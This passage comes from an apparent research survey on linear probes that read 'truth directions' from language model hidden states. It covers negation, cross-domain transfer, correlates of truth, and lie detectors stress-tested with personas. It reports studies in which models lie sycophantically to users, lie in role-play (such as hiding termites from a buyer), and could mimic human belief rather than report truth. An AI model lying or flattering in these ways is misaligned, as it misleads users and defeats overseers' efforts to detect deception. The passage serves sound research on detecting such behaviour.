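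In the bottom row, the difference-of-means direction for likely text came from passages with no truth labels, yet in the 13B model it moved false statements nearly as far as the direction from cities did (0.70 against 0.77). This makes it harder to attribute these results to truth alone. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this may be because probability and truth match closely in the translations. If so, translations are a poor test of whether truth or likelihood produces the effect, and the classification results on negated statements are better evidence. It is also unexplained why adding "smaller than" to "larger than" improved the probes' accuracy on translations but cut the difference-of-means effect on false statements in the 13B model from 0.71 to 0.26.

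### Why a probe reverses on negated sentences

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, offered a precise account of the negation problem. They took statements on six topics, made a negated version of each, and worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They read hidden states at layer 12, where the gap between true and false statements was largest relative to the variation within each group. They approximated every hidden state as

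a_ij ≈ μ_i + τ_ij t_G + τ_ij p_i t_P

Here a_ij is the hidden state of statement j in dataset i, and μ_i is the average hidden state of that dataset. The truth label τ_ij is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. The polarity p_i is +1 for an affirmative dataset and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction, t_G, points from false to true whatever the polarity. The polarity-sensitive direction, t_P, points from false to true in affirmative sentences and from true to false in negated ones. The researchers used least squares to fit both vectors, which are the same for every topic.

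Suppose that hidden states have only two numbers, with t_G = (1, 0) and t_P = (0, 2). After subtracting the dataset average μ_i, the four cases are:

| Statement | τ | p | Hidden state minus μ | Score along t_G | Score along t_P | Score along t_G + t_P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | (1, 2) | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | +1 | (−1, −2) | −1 | −4 | −5 |
| Paris is not in Japan | +1 | −1 | (1, −2) | 1 | −4 | −3 |
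| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | (−1, 2) | −1 | 4 | 3 |

Scores along t_P are high for both sentences about France and low for both about Japan. In this example, t_P tracks whether the city and country belong together, regardless of what the sentence asserts about them. Marks and Tegmark had proposed a feature of this kind, "close association", to explain the opposed directions they saw in early layers.

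A probe trained only on the first two sentences can't separate t_G from t_P, because both point from false to true in those sentences. The difference of means is (2, 4), which is 2(t_G + t_P), so the probe scores statements along (1, 2). As the last column shows, it gets both affirmative sentences right, but it scores the true negated sentence −3 and the false one 3, so it gets both of those wrong.

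The reversal depends on the lengths of the two vectors. Along t_G + t_P, the gap between true and false negated statements is

(t_G + t_P) · 2(t_G − t_P) = 2(|t_G|² − |t_P|²)

which is 2(1 − 4) = −6 in the example. A difference-of-means probe trained on affirmative sentences therefore reverses on negated ones if t_P is the longer vector. If the two are equally long, it can't separate negated statements at all, and if t_G is longer, it still works, though with a smaller gap. At layer 12, Bürger and colleagues found that a direction trained on affirmative sentences failed to separate negated ones, as it should when the lengths are similar. The near-zero AUROC that Poulis and colleagues measured in earlier layers of a closely related model fits a longer t_P, and they found that t_P does dominate there before giving way to t_G.

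Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements removes the problem. In the example, the t_P terms cancel, so the two true statements average (1, 0) and the two false ones average (−1, 0). The difference of means is (2, 0), which is parallel to t_G.

Bürger and colleagues tested the two directions on real hidden states by fitting them on all topics but one and classifying the statements on the remaining topic. The general direction was highly accurate on both affirmative and negated statements. The polarity-sensitive direction was accurate on affirmative statements but had close to zero accuracy on negated ones.

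Principal component analysis gave a similar result. Bürger and colleagues first averaged the activations for true statements and for false statements within each dataset to remove variation unrelated to truth. With affirmative statements alone, one component explained about 60% of the remaining variation. With both affirmative and negated statements, the first two components together explained more than 60%, and they lay close to t_G and t_P, with cosine similarities of 0.87 and 0.93 (1 means the same direction). Adding sentences with "and" and "or" produced no significant third component. The same two-dimensional structure appeared in Gemma-7B and Llama-2-13B, and the final version of the paper added Mistral-7B.

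But polarity doesn't account for every reversal. In Llama-3-8B, number comparisons separated along t_G but not along t_P, as if their polarity were zero. The equation therefore doesn't explain why the directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" were opposed in Llama-13B. Some other correlate must account for that reversal, perhaps one tied to the size of the first number.

### How far the general direction carries

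In these tests of t_G, Bürger and colleagues subtracted each test dataset's average before classifying its statements, which isn't possible when judging a single new sentence. They therefore built a classifier that doesn't need that average. It combines the score along t_G with a second score for whether the sentence is negated, because affirmative and negated sentences need slightly different thresholds. It also multiplies the t_G score by the square root of the number of tokens, because scores shrink as sentences get longer.

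| Test | Their classifier | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Topics absent from training | 94% | 95% |
| Sentences with "and" or "or" | 75% | 70% |
| Clear lies and truthful replies in role-play | 95% | 79% |

On new topics, ordinary logistic regression did as well once its training data included both affirmative and negated statements, so the balanced data matter more there than the special method. The two methods differed most on role-play scenarios that did or didn't give the model a reason to lie. In one, the model played an estate agent under pressure to sell a house with hidden termites, and a buyer asked about insects. The lead researcher sorted 208 of the model's replies by hand, and the test used the 49 lies and 55 truthful answers that were unambiguous. This is a small sample of easy cases, but the model produced the statements itself in conversation, and the classifier had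 been trained only on simple factual sentences. In the final version of their paper, Bürger and colleagues report 94% accuracy both on factual statements and on lies.

The general direction doesn't capture all the information about truth. After the researchers removed both t_G and t_P, a probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, so some features correlate with truth only within a topic. A probe trained on the remaining information in affirmative and negated sentences failed to transfer, but adding "and" sentences to its training data restored transfer to compound sentences. Compound sentences therefore seem to involve further structure, though it added little to accuracy.

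The evidence for linear separation is strong for short, uncontroversial factual statements. In several models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, one direction separates true from false statements across unrelated topics and in both affirmative and negated sentences, as long as the data used to find the direction include both kinds of sentence. Neither the wording of those sentences nor the likelihood of the text explains this separation. However, Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they can't distinguish truth from common belief with their data.

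To test a truth direction on claims about human motives, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, trained four copies of Qwen3-32B on invented documents, each set attributing a different motive to people who use AI assistants. They fitted the direction on the original model, using statements about cities and Spanish translations and their negations, and applied it unchanged to the four copies. In each copy, the hidden states for claims from its own documents lay further toward "true" than those for the competing claims, and the effect survived negation. They take this as evidence that the copies had absorbed the claims as beliefs. This interpretation assumes that a direction learned from cities and vocabulary measures the same thing when the subject is human motives.

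## Is there one truth direction or many?

Kumar and colleagues' test and the argument about weak supervision both depend on a truth direction carrying over to a new subject. Researchers disagree about how well truth directions generalize, partly because they have tested different things.

### Variety in the training data

A probe trained on one dataset can do little better than guessing on others. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a linear probe on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The probe was 82% accurate on new TruthfulQA questions but averaged only 54% on eight other datasets, where guessing gives 50%.

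They then trained the probe on 41 datasets covering 14 kinds of task and tested it on three held-out kinds: sentence completion, short factual questions and summaries. Average accuracy rose to 69% with logistic regression and 70% with the difference of means, compared with 65% when the model was asked directly whether each answer was correct. Variety mattered much more than quantity, since ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800. One would expect this if each added dataset helps cancel correlates of truth specific to the others.

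An accuracy of 70% still leaves many errors and is below the 79% that logistic regression reached when its training data included the test datasets. The probe's input combined the outputs of selected attention heads from several layers into one long vector, so its success does not show that a single direction at a single layer represents truth. GPT-4 wrote the false answers for some datasets, which may have left a stylistic clue common to the training and test data.

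In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes only on simple statements of the kind Bürger and colleagues used. In Llama-3.1-8B, these probes transferred to sentences with "and" or "or", exam questions, trivia, and questions about a supplied passage. About 55% of the model's sampled trivia answers were correct. The probe classified 80% of the answers as true, and 64% of those were correct.

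Bao and colleagues attribute earlier probes' failures on negated statements to weak models rather than to the probes themselves. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B, succeeded on four in Llama-3.1-8B, and succeeded on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. However, they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, so even a probe only slightly better than chance would count.

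### Where transfer breaks down

The main evidence against a general direction comes from studies of models' own answers. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) had Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct answer questions from seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading passages, biology and mathematics. They trained a probe on each dataset to predict whether the model's answers were right. Probes transferred among the general-knowledge datasets but mostly failed to transfer between those datasets and the biology or mathematics ones.

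Most pairs of probe directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5, which the researchers describe as nearly orthogonal. That cutoff is too loose to show that two directions are unrelated. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, while two random directions in this model's 3,584-dimensional space would typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

They also trained sparse probes, which use only a few entries of the hidden state, and found that most pairs of probes shared less than 15% of those entries. But when several entries carry the same information, which ones a sparse probe uses is somewhat arbitrary. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) found sparse sets of neurons in Gemma 3 4B that only partly overlapped across three question-answering datasets, yet each probe did better than chance on the two datasets it wasn't trained on.

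Azizian and colleagues' tests on mixtures of tasks are harder to dismiss. When they trained a probe on six datasets and tested it on the seventh, performance fell substantially. Even the best weighted sum of the six separate directions performed worse than a probe trained on the seventh dataset, and a nonlinear probe did no better. However, a probe trained on all seven datasets performed almost as well as the seven specialised probes.

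In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) tested whether their probes transferred among ten datasets. Most of the probes beat chance on datasets they were not trained on, but so did a simpler measure of confidence, the lowest score the model gave to any token in its answer. After subtracting this measure's performance, the researchers found little transfer except between tasks that need similar skills, such as recalling facts. They conclude that models encode several distinct notions of truth.

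In both studies, the labels record whether the model made an error, not whether it represents a statement as false. A model that has learned a misconception may process its wrong answer just as it would a right one, with no sign of falsehood to detect. An arithmetic slip may also leave different traces from a gap in knowledge. These results are therefore better evidence that error detection depends on the task than that there is no general truth direction.

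### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that the two sides are compatible. They propose that a model has some directions that work in every domain, some that work in only one, and others in between. Their main experiments used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and five kinds of truth:

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Definitional | "A triangle has three sides" |
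| Empirical | "Water boils at 100°C at sea level" |
| Logical | "If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C" |
| Fictional | "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" |
| Ethical | A description of an act, followed by "This is wrong" or "This is not wrong" |

Gemini 3 Pro wrote about 1,200 claims for each of the first four kinds. The 4,000 ethical examples came from an existing collection of everyday moral judgments.

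The researchers also built two datasets of lies. For sycophantic lying, they recorded the model's answers to science and mathematics questions, then asked again with a biography of an expert user who preferred a particular answer. They counted it as a lie when the model abandoned its first answer for the user's. In the matching honest case, the user preferred the answer the model had already given.

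In the second dataset, expectation-inverted lying, the researchers told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person and then presented true and false statements. They labelled the true statements as lies because the user would expect falsehoods.

Probes trained and tested on the same domain had an AUROC above 0.95. Probes trained on any one of the five kinds of truth also worked well on the other four, but scored only about 0.55 on both kinds of lying, where 0.5 is chance. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lying scored about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth, which means it ranked true and false statements the wrong way round more often than not. A single probe trained on all the domains together performed about as well on each as the best single-domain probe.

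Because the labels are reversed in expectation-inverted lying, a probe that tracked factual truth regardless of the instruction would have an AUROC near 0 there, and one that tracked whether a statement suited the assigned role would have an AUROC near 1. A score of 0.55 fits neither pattern. The jointly trained probe has to score a true statement high in the ordinary setting and low after the instruction to be dishonest. Its success shows that one direction can fit all these labels, but that direction cannot simply represent factual truth.

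### A better way to compare directions

Ordinary cosine similarity between probes was a poor predictor of which ones transfer. It explained 56% of the variation in AUROC across pairs of domains in this study, and 35% of the variation in performance loss in Azizian and colleagues'. Hidden states vary mostly along a few directions, fewer than 100 of 8,192 in Ying and colleagues' data. A probe's weights along the other directions hardly affect its scores but count fully toward the ordinary cosine.

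The covariance-weighted cosine, also called the Mahalanobis cosine, corrects for this:

cos_Σ(u, v) = uᵀΣv / (√(uᵀΣu) × √(vᵀΣv))

Here u is the probe direction from the training domain, v is the direction from a probe trained on the test domain, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data. The formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, because the numerator is the covariance of the scores and the denominator is the product of their standard deviations.

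Suppose hidden states have two uncorrelated entries, with variances of 100 and 0.01. The directions (1, 5) and (1, −5) have an ordinary cosine of −0.92, so they look nearly opposite. Weighted by the variances, their cosine is 0.995, because the second entry barely varies and probes along either direction rank statements almost entirely by the first.

Across pairs of domains, the weighted cosine predicted AUROC with an R² of 0.98. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, later derived why the relationship is so close to a straight line. Let s be the gap between the transferred probe's mean scores for true and false test statements, measured in within-class standard deviations. If the two classes are equally common and the scores in each are normally distributed, then

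AUROC = Φ(s/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the test domain's own probe separates the classes very well, then also

cos_Σ(u, v) ≈ s/√(4 + s²)

Both quantities level off at similar rates as s grows, so they rise almost in proportion. At s = 1 the AUROC is 0.76 and the weighted cosine is 0.45. At s = 2 they are 0.92 and 0.71. The relationship held with an R² above 0.93 in three models, at several layers and in domains unrelated to truth, but R² fell to 0.79 with difference-of-means directions.

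The derivation also makes the 0.98 less surprising. The test domain's own probe separates true from false statements almost perfectly, so its scores are nearly equivalent to the labels, and any probe whose scores correlate with them will also rank the statements well. The measure can show that two directions with a low ordinary cosine rank statements similarly, but finding v requires labelled examples from the test domain, so the measure can't predict transfer to a domain without labels.

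### Removing what the domains share

Truth directions that work across domains can coexist with ones that work in only one, so testing how well probes transfer can miss either kind. To look for both, Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all domains, removed its direction from the hidden states, trained another on what was left, and repeated the process. The first five directions were at right angles to one another, and each worked across the domains. The first was 85% accurate on logical claims and 100% accurate on an existing dataset in which a model lies about insider trading. This model therefore has no unique "general truth direction", even if general directions exist.

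They next removed the directions shared by all domains and by several smaller groups of domains, then trained new probes on each domain separately. Most of these were accurate in their own domain and near chance elsewhere. This fits with domain-specific truth directions, but the signal left after so much removal could also come from clues in how each dataset was written. The researchers acknowledge that their machine-written claims may contain such clues.

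Another experiment used an erasure method called LEACE to remove all linear information about truth in one domain, and then retrained the probes. Probes for the other domains still worked perfectly on their own domains, failed on the erased domain as expected, and transferred to some of the remaining domains but not others. The researchers fitted a model of overlapping groups of directions to these results, and it assigned the most capacity to groups shared by three to six domains. They call this structure "patchwork" and argue that it causes some of the transfer failures, which are not only due to a lack of variety in the training data.

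How a model represents truth also depends on its training. Developers make a chat model by further training a base model, which has learned only to predict text. Probes trained on the non-ethical kinds of truth detected sycophantic lying with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of two Llama models, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the 70B and 8B chat versions. Two Qwen models showed a similar change only when the researchers put a heavier penalty on large probe weights. Ying and colleagues suggest that this separation between sycophantic lying and other kinds of truth may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic, though they did not test whether undoing it would reduce sycophancy.

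Finally, they tested whether the directions affect a model's answers. They steered Llama-8B at layer 15 on 1,024 factual questions, each paired with the correct answer and a wrong answer of the same type, and measured the change in

log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

Domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, which increased the ratio of the two probabilities by about 5%. The general direction lowered the difference by 0.07, which cut the ratio by about 7%. Both effects were largest on questions where the model already strongly favoured the correct answer, and neither type of direction reliably corrected mistakes.

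The comparison somewhat favours the domain-specific directions, because many of them came from factual datasets that resemble the test questions. The researchers also fitted the general direction partly to sycophancy data, and the sycophancy-specific direction did even more harm than the general one. Still, the experiment provides no evidence that the model relies on the general direction when it answers factual questions.

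### More steps, later layers

Most of the claims in these datasets take little work to judge. Poulis and colleagues instead kept the subject fixed and increased the number of steps needed to reach a verdict:

| Task | What the model must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| F0 | Recall one fact | "The city of Paris is in France." |
| F1 | Recall one fact and handle "not" | "The city of Paris is not in Australia." |
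| F2 | Recall two facts joined by "and" | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany |
| F3 | Count over two cities | Exactly 2 of these are in France: Paris, Marseille |
| F4 | Count over five cities | Exactly 2 of these five cities are in Germany |
| F5 | Make two counts over six cities | Exactly 2 of these six are in Germany and 1 in Greece |
| A1 | One arithmetic operation | 37 + 15 = 52 |
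| A2 | Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 |
| A3 | Three operations | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 |

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes for F0 to F3 became almost perfect in the early to middle layers, while probes for F4, F5 and arithmetic peaked much later. F3 probably behaves like F2 because the model can check both cities without counting. When the list grew from two cities to three, the best AUROC dropped from about 1.0 to about 0.8, and adding a fourth and fifth city made little difference. Counting therefore seems to be the obstacle, although longer sentences may contribute.

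The layer matters even for simple facts. By the middle layers, the F0 probe no longer reversed on negated sentences. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction explained about 38% of the variance related to truth, and the general direction explained 10%. By layer 12, where Bürger and colleagues found their two-dimensional subspace, each explained about 33%. Bao and colleagues read each model at a single layer, so some of the failures they attribute to weaker models might disappear a few layers later.

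By layer 25, probes sometimes transferred very well between simple tasks. A probe trained on single arithmetic operations had an average AUROC of 0.96 on F0 to F2, even though sums and sentences about cities look almost nothing alike. But transfer weakened as the number of steps grew. A probe trained on F3 scored only 0.57 on F4, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on F4 itself. A probe trained on two-step arithmetic scored below 0.65 on three-step arithmetic.

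Instructions changed the directions too. Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. For F0 to F2, the new probe directions were almost orthogonal to the old ones by ordinary cosine. That is a weak measure, so the drops in AUROC are better evidence. When probes trained without the instruction were tested on prompts that included it, AUROC fell sharply at some layers for F0 and F1 and more consistently for the counting tasks.

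Yet asking for a verdict also improved some transfer. Averaged over several such instructions, the A1 probe's AUROC on F0 to F2 rose from 0.96 to 1.0, and the A2 probe's rose from a weak score to 0.96. Neither a nonsense sentence of the same length nor an instruction just to read the statement produced this improvement. Removing "Answer:" left the directions close to those found without an instruction, so the change seems to need both the question and the cue to answer. No instruction made probes transfer well to the harder counting tasks. All four models in the study had fewer than 10 billion parameters, so larger models might handle the extra steps better.

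### What failed transfer means

When a probe fails in a new domain, the model may have no truth direction that covers both domains, or it may have one that the probe's training data did not isolate. Failures on negated statements were mostly of the second kind, since adding such statements to the training data fixed them without changing the model.

In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026) tried another way to fix the data. They appended "True" or "False" to a model's own answer and trained nonlinear probes to predict whether that word was accurate. Each answer type appeared equally often with each word, so clues such as an answer's length could not predict the label. They trained on one trivia dataset and tested on two others, using three small models. Their probes beat conventional ones in five of the six tests, although conventional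 probes had done better on the original dataset in two of the three models. This is consistent with conventional probes relying on clues that don't carry over to other datasets, but the two methods also read different tokens, which could explain some of the difference.

Even so, the AUROCs on the new datasets ranged only from 0.57 to 0.74, and linear probes did worse in five of the six tests. Bhandari and colleagues conclude that a single direction misses part of the signal. Their labels may exaggerate how much it misses, because the correct response depends on both whether the answer is true and which word is appended. If a model represents these separately, only a nonlinear probe can combine them to identify the correct response.

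If a probe trained on several domains together classifies statements correctly in all of them, that is weaker evidence for a shared truth direction than it appears, because the probe can combine separate directions. Suppose hidden states have three numbers, and true and false statements lie at (1, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 0) in geography, (0, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 0) in arithmetic, and (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, −1) in ethics. Each domain then has its own truth direction, at right angles to the other two. A probe trained on geography and arithmetic together can still learn (1, 1, 0), which gives every true statement in both domains a score of 1 and every false one −1. The same probe gives every ethics statement a score of 0, so it can't distinguish true from false there.

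Azizian and colleagues' results look similar. Summing the weights of their separate probes worked about as well as training one probe on all seven datasets, but a probe trained on six did not work on the seventh. Ying and colleagues also suggest that their general directions may be sums of domain-specific ones, which would explain why the general directions detect truth but don't steer the model.

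Partial sharing between domains explains more of the results than entirely separate truth directions do. Probes trained on sums can classify sentences about cities, and probes trained on definitions can work on fiction, which would not happen if the domains shared nothing. Simple factual claims have a good deal in common, while multi-step problems and sycophantic answers have less. It is uncertain how much less, because a probe trained on one task at a time can miss a direction that training on a better mixture of tasks would reveal.

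Testing whether a truth direction is general requires leaving whole domains out of training. Liu and colleagues did this with 41 training datasets and got about 70% accuracy, while Azizian and colleagues did it with six and saw performance collapse on some tasks. In the second study, the probes accepted 34% of wrong answers on the left-out task on average, and at least 69% in the worst fifth of tests. With a more cautious threshold, they accepted an average of 9% of wrong answers but only 24% of correct ones.

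Ying and colleagues evaluated their jointly trained probe only on domains represented in its training data, so they did not test whether it works on new ones. They warn that even a broadly trained detector may miss new kinds of deception.

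## Does the direction track truth or something that goes with it?

A probe that works in every domain a researcher tries may still be tracking a property that merely accompanies truth in all of them. Adding domains helps only if some of the new ones include true statements that lack the property or false statements that have it.

### Two features that agree in training

Suppose a model represents two features of each statement. One is t, which is +1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false. The other is l, which is +1 if the statement is likely text and −1 if it is unlikely. A linear probe then gives each statement the score

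a·t + b·l

If t and l agree on every training example, the score a·t + b·l equals (a + b)·t, and the probe is perfect on those examples whenever a + b is positive. The weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.3, 0.7) therefore do equally well in training. On new statements where l = −t, the score becomes (a − b)·t, which has the wrong sign if b exceeds a. The probe with weights (0.3, 0.7) then gives true statements −0.4 and false ones 0.4, so its AUROC is 0.

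The ratio of a to b depends on how far each feature shifts the hidden state, not on the labels. Suppose truth shifts the hidden state by t·u and likelihood shifts it by l·v, with the vectors u and v at right angles. The difference of means is then 2(u + v), which makes a proportional to |u|² and b proportional to |v|². The probe therefore mostly follows whichever feature causes the larger shift, whatever the researcher calls it. The reversal on negated sentences was an example, with l standing for whether the city is in the country named.

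Adding training examples where l = −t prevents the reversal, but the probe may still use the correlate. Classifying both kinds of example perfectly only requires a > |b|. Weights of a = 1 and b = 0.9 meet this condition, but the probe would still reverse on examples where l = −2t, because 1 − 1.8 is negative.

Likelihood is only one of truth's correlates:

| Correlate | Why it goes with truth | Where the two come apart |
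|---|---|---|
| Likely text | On plain matters of fact, people mostly write true sentences | "The city of Paris is not in Australia" is true but rarely written |
| Common human belief | Researchers choose statements that nobody disputes | Many people think bats are blind |
| The current persona's belief | The default assistant is usually right about simple facts | The model is playing a flat-earther |
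| Compliance with instructions | Developers train chat models to answer honestly | A prompt demands the answer "No" to every question |
| Coherence with the context | True statements fit with other true statements | A conversation has built on a false claim |

Marks and Tegmark's likelihood test is evidence that the direction doesn't track only how likely the text is, but it leaves the other explanations open. One serious alternative, given how models learn, is that the direction tracks what the persona believes. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) argues that a language model starts with no commitment to any set of beliefs, and that the context narrows down the beliefs of a hypothetical author. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) discusses a related hypothesis, that models learn to tell truthful characters from untruthful ones in their pretraining text.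 A "truth direction" might then measure what sort of author would write a sentence.

### The human simulator

The thought experiment about the guarded diamond shows why common human belief is the hardest correlate to remove. Christiano and colleagues imagine that the AI predicts events in the vault with a network of variables linked by probabilities, and that people reason with a simpler one. The AI might record what is at every point in space, while a person thinks in terms of "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag".

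The direct translator converts the AI's variables into the person's. To say where the diamond is, it searches the AI's record for the point that contains the diamond and reports which of the person's categories that point falls into. The human simulator does not use that record and instead runs the person's network on the video and the list of actions.

The developers could get reliable labels from scenarios run by a weak AI, whose attempts at tampering are obvious to anyone watching. But people judge those scenarios correctly, so the translator and the simulator give the same answers on all of them, and the labels can't be used to tell the two apart.

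This is the two-feature problem again, where the feature that goes with truth is the conclusion a person would reach. A researcher can fix a probe that fails on "not" by adding negated sentences to its training data. The same remedy is unavailable here, because someone would have to know the right answers to questions that every labeller gets wrong.

*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) reports that linear probes on two small models (7 billion parameters each) could decode both what a character in a story believes and what an all-knowing observer would believe, though they were more accurate for the observer. A probe trained only on questions where the two agree could therefore learn to track either one's beliefs.

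Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of whether a probe finds truth or something that goes with it, using an artificial character who makes mistakes. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, they fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when "Bob" appeared. In one of their 12 datasets, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. In another, he says that two sentences contradict each other whenever the second contains a word like "not".

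The researchers trained linear probes only on Alice's prompts, where the correct answer and the model's output are the same, and then applied the probes to Bob's. In the middle layers, the probes' predictions mostly matched the correct answer even though the model's output was wrong. The best method recovered 89% of the difference in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts. When trained only on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones, it recovered 75%, for an AUROC of about 0.79 between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87.

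This result is encouraging, but Bob is a weak stand-in for a mistaken human. His errors follow short rules that the models learned during brief fine-tuning, while human opinion appears throughout a model's pretraining text. For sums, the model also has to work out the right answer before it can change the first digit, so we should expect to find some trace of it. The sentence task doesn't have this problem, and the best method did well there too. In later layers, it was harder to predict whether a probe would follow the truth or the model's output.

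### Falsehoods told in character

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, set truth against several correlates at once. They used system prompts, the instructions that precede a conversation, to give models 15 personas whose beliefs contradict established facts. Five personas exist in the real world, such as a flat-earther and an astrologer. Five are fictional, such as a wizard from the Harry Potter books, and five are historical, such as a medieval physician. Each model answered yes-or-no questions in a short sentence, once in character and once as a helpful assistant. The conspiracy theorist, for example, had to say whether the 1969 Moon landing was staged.

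The researchers kept only questions that all three models (Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B) answered correctly as the assistant and wrongly in character. This left 1,486 questions and 8,916 responses, two per model for each question. They count an answer as a lie if it contradicts the default belief, which is what the assistant consistently says when it has no incentive to lie. A flat-earther persona therefore "lies" when it says the Earth is flat. They chose this definition because the user receives the same misinformation whatever is going on inside the model.

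In these responses, every false answer followed a persona prompt and every true one followed the assistant prompt, so a probe could succeed just by detecting the system prompt. The researchers therefore also inserted both the true and the false answer after the same persona prompt. There, the model is unlikely to give the true answer, which goes against both the instructions and the persona's beliefs.

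To find out which of these matters, they built three further datasets:

- **Likelihood** (200 responses). The model sees a long quiz in which wrong answers earn points and nearly every earlier answer is wrong. The wrong answer to the next question is then always the more likely one.
- **Persona belief** (200 responses). The prompt says that a character named Nora privately thinks 7 × 6 is 13, and that the reply may agree or disagree with her.
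- **Compliance** (400 responses). The prompt requires an answer in square brackets. For 7 + 6, the correct answer appears in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets, or the other way round when the prompt requires round brackets.

They tested eight linear probes from earlier work, one of them in two versions, along with a new one. The main difference between them is the training data. These are the AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B:

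| Training data | Own prompts | Same persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple facts, plain text | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| Simple facts, stated by the assistant in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Facts after an instruction to be honest or untruthful | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Facts after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
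| Role-play with a reason to lie or be honest | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| The model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| "Yes" against "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| "Yes" against "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
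| New probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Every earlier probe failed at least one of the three correlate tests on this model. All but one scored below chance on compliance, most far below. The exception, which comes from a single question about deception, reversed completely on persona belief. The two probes trained on simple facts follow the method of Marks and Tegmark and of Bürger and colleagues, which includes both affirmative and negated sentences in the training data. This solved the negation problem but did not help with compliance, which did not vary in the training data. Compliance may also help explain why truth probes did so badly on sycophantic lies, where the user wants the false answer.

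The "Did you lie?" probe fell from 0.90 to 0.33 when both answers followed the persona prompt. The same probe scored 0.99 when both answers followed the ordinary assistant prompt, so inserted text alone doesn't explain the drop. The probe ranks the answers correctly when the true answer is also the expected one, and reverses the ranking when it isn't.

### How far the new probe answers the objection

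The new probe is trained on the same simple facts in a chat, along with questions that have a forced answer. For example, the system prompt might tell the model always to answer "No", and the user then asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The researchers insert "Yes" and "No" in turn as the answer and label "Yes" as true, although the model assigns over 99% of the probability to "No". In these examples, which make up a third of the training data, the true answer is unlikely and disobeys the instruction.

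The added examples account for most of the improvement over the older chat probe. A version trained with no new topics, only forced answers about the same cities and translations, scored 0.975 under the shared persona prompt and 1.000 on compliance. The weak result for plain-text facts comes mostly from where the probe reads. Moving it from the statement's last token to the marker that ends the turn raised its score on the personas from 0.63 to 0.90.

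Perfect scores on likelihood and compliance are unsurprising, as von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge, because the probe was trained on examples where truth conflicted with those correlates. The persona results are better evidence because nothing in the training data described a character with false beliefs, yet the probe scored 0.90 on Gemma 3 and 0.99 on Gemma 4 when both answers appeared under the persona prompt. So for short answers to simple questions, these models have a linear signal that follows the assistant's view even while they play a character who rejects it.

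But a perfect AUROC shows only that truth outweighs the correlate in that dataset, as with the weights (1, 0.9). The probe was weakest on fictional personas, scoring only 0.69 for the Harry Potter wizard on Gemma 3. The researchers suggest that the training data contains so much text about these fictional worlds that models entangle facts about them with facts about the real one.

The three datasets also don't cover every correlate. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.99 on all three but 0.17 under the shared persona prompt, so something the datasets don't cover must have reversed it. The new probe could have a similar weakness that no dataset yet tests for.

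### When the conversation gets longer

Lampinen, Li and colleagues had already tried much the same remedy on Gemma 3 27B in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (January 2026), and their experiment gives a specific reason for caution. They first fitted a factuality direction on ordinary yes-or-no questions. It reversed after the user declared an "opposite day" and the model gave a few opposite answers. They then added opposite-day examples to the training data, labelled by whether each answer was factually true, and fitted the direction again.

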